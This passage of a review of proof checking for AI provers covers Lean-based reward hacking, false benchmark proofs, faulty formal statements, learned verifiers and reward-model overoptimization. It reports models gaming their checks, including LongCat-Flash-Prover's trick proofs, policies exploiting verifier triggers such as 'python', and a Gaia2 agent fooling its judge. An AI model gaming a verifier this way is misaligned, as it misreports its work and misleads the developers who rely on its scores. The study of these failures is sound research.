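| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target statement also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Whole file also passes the structure test | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that passed both original tests failed the new one. The repaired model scores much lower on the old tests, but it produced 74% more proofs that passed all three. Reward hacking had therefore both inflated the score and displaced real proofs, presumably because training did little to encourage hard arguments when a trick earned the same reward.

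The repair didn't remove the habit completely. Of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the original tests, 203 still failed the structure test, though they no longer earned a reward. Some of the other 499 could use a trick that the structure test misses, since its developers wrote it after studying the tricks they had found. All of these problems came from the training set, so the table doesn't show how much the repair improved the model on new problems.

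AlphaProof had less opportunity to cheat in this way. Its network writes tactics to prove a fixed statement and never edits the rest of the file, and the final check inspects the axioms used in every proof. Hubert and colleagues report no similar episode.

### False proofs in published results

The same kind of problem has affected reported scores. Versions of Lean before 4.20 had a bug that could let an unfinished proof pass as finished, without the usual placeholder warning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025, depended on this bug. One was for a miniF2F problem and two were for PutnamBench problems.

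Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, compared repeated sampling with a tree search that gives more attempts to lines of argument whose proofs have compiled, and checked which axioms each compiled proof depended on. On PutnamBench, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model again produced proofs that compiled and didn't contain the word `sorry`, but still depended on a placeholder.

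| Attempts per problem | False proofs removed, repeated sampling | False proofs removed, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

These numbers matter because scores on the 659-problem benchmark are also small. With a different model, the tree search solved 26 problems using 32 attempts per problem, and repeated sampling solved 18. Eleven false proofs would be enough to reverse that eight-problem difference.

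In Vamshi and Yang's counts, more attempts turned up more false proofs with both methods. The selection effect from the first section could have contributed, since a search that rewards compilation could favour attempts that exploit the bug. But Vamshi and Yang explicitly decline to attribute the false proofs to the search, and their counts alone don't show that it was responsible.

### Faulty statements in the benchmarks

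A prover can also give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Some of the most common mistakes in translating problems into Lean come from its conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A translator who picks the wrong kind of number can therefore make a problem impossible or trivial. For example, "(*n* − 1) + 1 = *n*" is true in ordinary mathematics, but for Lean's natural numbers it is false when *n* is 0, because the left side is 1. The statement "*n* − (*n* + 1) = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true for Lean's natural numbers.

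Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such hazards and ran them on 13 published variants of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. When a program found a subtraction that might go below zero, for example, it first tried to prove that this couldn't happen, and reported the statement only if the proof failed. The programs produced 4,833 findings.

For 398 of these, the programs also produced a Lean-checkable proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 399.) Half of the 398 findings, 199, come from one version of the ProverBench benchmark. They concern files that introduce their own axioms or contain placeholders, either of which a prover might cite instead of proving the theorem.

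None of these figures is an error rate. The 13 variants include seven versions of miniF2F, so the same faulty problem can be counted several times, and one statement can trigger more than one warning. Most findings are only warnings, and in a test on ProverBench, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of them as false alarms. The programs also miss mistakes in meaning, so the count leaves out some faulty problems.

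Contradictory assumptions are especially misleading, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. An earlier version of one problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, assumed that a pattern had no period smaller than a certain number. But it was easy to prove in Lean that a smaller period existed, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics. Other translations omit part of the problem. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version left out the equality cases.

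To see how such faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements with proven defects that made them impossible to prove. Both provers they tested scored 0 on the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Impossible problems therefore lower a prover's score, though the effect here was small because most of the corrected problems were still too hard. Statements that are too weak raise it, and the provers' scores fell on a corrected version of ProofNet. One benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are right.

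Provers are good at exposing faulty statements because they tend to find the easy proofs that the faults allow. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof, which was valid but didn't answer his question.

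Language models can help check a translation against the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. In a test with 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mistakes, but only 24% of the mistakes it reported were real. Such errors also cast some doubt on very high scores for automatic translation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports success on between 97% and 100% of the problems in seven benchmarks when the model can use its checking tools. A problem counts as a success if at least one of eight attempts is acceptable, and a language model judges whether the meaning is right. The same kind of judge also gives the translator feedback during its attempts, so the score partly measures how well the translator can satisfy the judge. AlphaProof's 60% is a much stricter figure because its translator had only one attempt at each problem and human experts judged the results.

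### What stricter tools can catch

A wrong statement, a fault in the software around the kernel and a fault in the kernel itself can each produce a proof that seems to establish something it doesn't, but they need different remedies.

| What is wrong | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | Erdős Problem 124 | A person who compares it with the original problem |
| The software around the kernel | LongCat-Flash-Prover's reward, the bug in older versions of Lean | A stricter final check |
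| The kernel | None in the studies described here | A second kernel, written independently |

A fault in the kernel would be the most serious kind, because one accepted proof of a contradiction would make every statement provable. It is also the least likely, since the kernel is small and many people have examined it. Some tactics weaken this protection by running compiled code and accepting the result without a full proof. Users then have to trust Lean's whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

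The Lean community has developed a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects tactics that could bypass the kernel. This blocks many of the ways around the kernel, including citing an axiom slipped into the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that it doesn't block all of them. For example, the bug in older versions of Lean operated at a lower level than the tactics that comparator restricts. They therefore also recommend using a repaired version of Lean and listing the axioms behind every proof. The strictest available check should also be part of the training reward, not just the final evaluation. The repair to LongCat-Flash-Prover supports this. If the researchers had used the structure test only to grade the finished model, they would have rejected the false proofs, but the model would still have learned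 to write them during training.

Comparator can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Some simple precautions make mistakes less likely. For example, when a translator mistypes a variable's name, Lean may silently treat the typo as a new variable, so the file compiles with a different meaning. Turning this feature off makes Lean report an error instead. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to read the statement.

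This is much less work than reading the proof. One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues published answers a question from the 2000 Putnam competition, which asks what the squares of infinitely many positive numbers can add up to if the numbers themselves add up to A. The statement takes three lines of Lean, while few mathematicians could follow AlphaProof's proof. But Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, and a reader who didn't know this would have no reason to check whether the three lines allow for it. The translation is correct because it says that A is greater than 0, so the sum of the original numbers has to converge.

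## Learned verifiers that accept or reject reasoning

Lean can check a proof only after someone has written both the theorem and the proof in its formal language. Most proofs exist only in ordinary language, and so does nearly all reasoning outside mathematics. For these, developers use a learned verifier to decide which reasoning to accept.

### Scoring the answer or every step

An outcome verifier reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A step verifier gives a probability for each step, based on the problem and the steps before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses their common names, outcome reward model (ORM) and process reward model (PRM).

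Suppose a truck carries three crates of four parcels each, and the driver unloads two parcels. A solution contains the steps 3 × 4 = 13 and 13 − 2 = 10. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right. An outcome verifier trained on this solution learns to treat it as correct, while a step verifier learns that the first step is wrong.

Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Step labels require either a person to read every step or some substitute. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one substitute, Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by sampling ways to continue from it. If six out of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step might get a label of 0.75. This label is more like a value function than a test of correctness, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail to reach the right answer after a correct one.

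That can help in tree search, where the verifier scores unfinished solutions and the search extends the most promising ones. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that ordinary verifiers may not account for where an unfinished solution is heading, so it trains a value model on final outcomes instead.

### Choosing the best of N answers

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N selection. One model writes N solutions, the verifier scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using school math problems that take two to eight steps. They trained a version of GPT-3 on example solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer.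 They then trained a second copy of the model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

With 100 solutions per test problem, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Results improved as the number of solutions increased to about 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which is the selection effect described in the first section.

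*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of verifier on harder competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The step verifier's score for a solution was the product of its step probabilities. For example, three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20 give 0.19, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

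Choosing solutions with the step verifier gave correct answers to 78.2% of 500 test problems. The step verifier beat the outcome verifier at every number of solutions per problem, up to 1,860, and its lead grew with that number. Because the two verifiers had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and training on step labels again gave better results. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, the step verifier reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

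Step labels matter less on easy problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that verifiers trained on outcomes did nearly as well as step-based feedback in school mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Cobbe, Lightman and their colleagues graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so their results don't show how often the reasoning was sound.

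### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the decline that Cobbe and colleagues had seen, using models that score answers to general requests instead of mathematics problems. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate those scores from 90,000 comparisons, then selected answers with a small model and checked their true reward.

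For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed the formula

R = *d* · (α − β · *d*), where *d* = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the original model would write. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors in the score reduce it. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = α/(2β).

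The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 are invented for this example and put the peak at *d* = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

| Answers (N) | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the gain. The answer selected from 60,000 is worse than the one selected from ten, although its score is higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

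Reinforcement learning can also use a learned score, by rewarding the model for high-scoring answers. The formula then becomes R = *d* · (α − β · ln *d*), with different constants. Training moves a model much further from its starting point than selection does, so the same *d* doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and their scores stayed useful for longer. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

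*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But using the formula to choose N in advance requires α and β, and fitting them requires the true rewards of at least some answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the original work found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

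### DeepSeekMath-V2

By 2025, training on final answers had brought language models close to perfect scores in several mathematics contests. This method doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary language and used it to reward a prover.

The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its score and *s* is theirs.

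This reward lets the verifier earn full marks on a proof that deserves a 0 by giving it a 0 and inventing a mistake. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's mark raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the accuracy of the scores. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it could come from analyses that get higher marks without being better.

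The prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

R = 0.76 · (verifier's score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment) · (meta-verifier's mark)

provided the answer has the right format. The table assumes that the meta-verifier always gives full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
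| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and a higher one still for correcting it. But the reward depends on the verifier's score, so a flawed proof gets the full reward if the verifier scores it 1 and the prover also rates it as perfect.

As the prover improves, its mistakes get harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. The system labels many of these itself by running several analyses of each new proof. If enough of them report a serious problem and the meta-verifier confirms it, the proof gets the low score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, it gets a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

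For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It revises the best proofs to fix the flaws found in them, stopping when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At China's 2024 olympiad, it solved four problems fully and one partly. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

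The experts' grades are the most important evidence because they show that the proofs weren't just good at satisfying the verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses and that the system typically identified the real faults in the others. That is encouraging, but the three competitions have only 24 problems in total. Experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It beat DeepMind's Deep Think, which had reached gold-medal level, on the basic half and was competitive on the advanced half. In a separate test on 91 easier problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is much weaker evidence because its own verifier did the grading.

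### How often frontier models accept invalid proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models could judge 888 university mathematics proofs written by language models and checked by experts. They deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge. The table also shows how often each model wrote valid proofs for a separate set of 200 undergraduate problems. A verifier the researchers had trained judged those proofs.

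| Model | Wrote a valid proof | Accepted valid proofs | Accepted invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% |

Even GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs. Suppose a prover solves a difficult problem in one attempt out of ten. Of 1,000 proofs, GPT-5.5 would accept 79 of the 100 valid ones and 240 of the 900 invalid ones, so about three-quarters of the accepted proofs would be wrong. The share would be lower if many of the invalid proofs had obvious mistakes, but a stronger prover makes fewer obvious mistakes.

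GPT-5.5 also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. It rejected 73.3% of them, but only 55.1% counted when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to match the experts'. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier is meant to address this problem. Kong and colleagues tested a similar reward in their own verifier, for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts. It raised the share of invalid proofs the verifier rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, on a small test set of 94 proofs.

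Step verifiers now commonly reason before scoring, too. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, which writes a rationale before it labels a step correct or incorrect. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step verifiers that only output a score usually fail on problems harder than those they trained on, and do worse than models that write a critique.

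Written reasoning may also make a verifier easier to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 papers on verifier errors, describes a study in which simple patterns fooled text-writing verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score held up well. A verifier that does better on ordinary solutions can therefore do worse on solutions designed to fool it.

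### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking a plan with an exact checker such as VAL is clearly easier than finding one. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that checking is also easier than generating for learned verifiers, and this assumption is the main reason to expect a model to improve by checking its own work.

Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models (counting two effort settings of GPT-5.5 separately) wrote and checked proofs for the same 31 graduate-level problems. Models that wrote more valid proofs were also much better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they accepted somewhat fewer of the valid proofs, so the correlation between proof writing and overall checking ability was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 often rejected valid proofs for leaving out routine details.

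The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, solved less than 6% of these problems, yet it rejected about a third of the invalid proofs for the right reasons and accepted 96% of the valid ones. So a model can learn something from reading a proof it could not have written, which supports a weak version of the claim. The strong version, that a model can reliably check whatever it can solve, looks wrong, because GPT-5.5 rarely leaves its own proofs incomplete but missed 25 such faults in other models' proofs.

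Finding a subtle gap in a ten-page proof may be nearly as hard as writing the proof, but confirming a gap that somebody has pointed out is much easier. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling relies on this difference, so it helps only if at least one analysis finds the gap.

### What training does to a verifier's mistakes

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the training objective as the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. Correct answers and accepted mistakes earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever the model produces more easily.

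Whether the model can learn to cause a verifier's errors therefore matters more than how often the verifier is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Random errors mostly slow learning, although in some experiments they also lowered final accuracy.

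Real verifiers have such triggers too. The survey reports that Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock openings, with no solution, an average of 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third, where a step verifier supplied the main reward, accuracy on Cobbe and colleagues' school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

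*Gaia2* (2026) reports a similar case in which an agent that used software tools learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the language model judging them accepted wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this exploit.

Anyone who reads the outputs can easily recognise these failures. A verifier that accepts subtly flawed proofs is more worrying, because the outputs still look like proofs. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That measurement used fixed sets of answers. According to the survey, nobody has yet directly measured how this kind of false acceptance changes during training.

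### One model as prover and verifier

Cobbe and colleagues kept the solver and the verifier separate to avoid overfitting, though the verifier worked slightly better when it started as a copy of the solver. DeepSeekMath-V2 links the two roles much more closely. Each round trains the verifier first, then trains a copy of it as the prover, and then combines both skills in the model from which the next verifier starts. The final system uses a single model as both prover and verifier.

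This lets the verifier learn from the prover's latest mistakes and lets the prover revise its work without outside help. Sharing parameters isn't enough to produce this ability. Before the special training, the prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults in them.

The main danger is that the prover and verifier make the same mistake. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a certain gap, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be about 0.1%. But if the model has learned a false theorem, the prover will use it and all 64 analyses may accept it. The automatic labelling would then give the proof a 1, and the next round would train the verifier to keep accepting the error. Shao and colleagues report no such case, and their spot checks were meant to catch one.

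Gupta and Joshi describe systems trained without any human labels, in which a model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. This can help on small problem sets, but in one longer run the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps while the reward itself kept rising. DeepSeekMath-V2 is better protected against this because it began with expert labels and its verifier examines the argument, but its later rounds also depend on the model's own judgement.

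### Fresh labels, several verifiers and less search

New human labels can correct a verifier where the prover has learned to exploit it. The formula for reinforcement learning suggests that splitting training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · *d* · ln *k* to the true reward. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, one run to *d* = 8 ends at a true reward of −0.3, while four rounds of *d* = 2 reach 5.2. This assumes that every round goes as well as the first, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't test.

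The choice of training examples affects how well a verifier works. Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling a convincing wrong solution is about as useful as labelling 2.6 random ones. When Kong and colleagues added difficult examples, most of them invalid proofs, their verifier rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs, up from 72.1%, but accepted 56.8% of valid ones, down from 66.1%. Adding repaired, valid proofs raised the acceptance rate for valid proofs to 81.4%.

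New labels can also leave other weaknesses in place. In one experiment in the survey, training a judge on known trick phrases prevented all eight collapses that occurred without this training. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time, much as new adversaries kept beating KataGo.

Using several verifiers helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Kong and colleagues ran their verifier eight times and accepted a proof only if every run accepted it. A single run accepted 23% of invalid proofs. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have accepted an invalid proof about eight times in a million. In fact, all eight accepted 15% of invalid proofs, so the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Different models share mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

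The simplest remedy is to limit the search. Cobbe and colleagues also improved results by letting the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer, so that the others could outvote one overrated solution. With 3,200 solutions, letting the top 30 or so vote worked best. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments this had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier. Developers also can't use the verifier's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true reward has peaked.

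### Using exact checks where they exist

An exact check on part of the work can stop a learned verifier's errors from building up. In one system described by Gupta and Joshi, a model's most common answer counted as correct only if Lean accepted a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as when it was trained with the true answers (35.56). Another system used a step verifier only when every attempt at a problem had failed the ordinary answer check. This kept the model from exploiting the step verifier, as happened when that verifier supplied the whole reward.

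*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) replaces the learned verifier with a separate symbolic checker for each theorem, for the narrow task of finding an example that refutes a false theorem. One of the researchers examined 101 accepted answers by hand, confirmed 99, and found no sign that training had exploited the checkers.

*LeanPRM* uses Lean's checks of individual steps to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. Lean can label more steps than human experts could, and its labels don't depend on another model's rating of the step. But the verifier is still a learned model, so it can make mistakes on arguments unlike those in its training data, and a prover trained against it could learn to find those mistakes.
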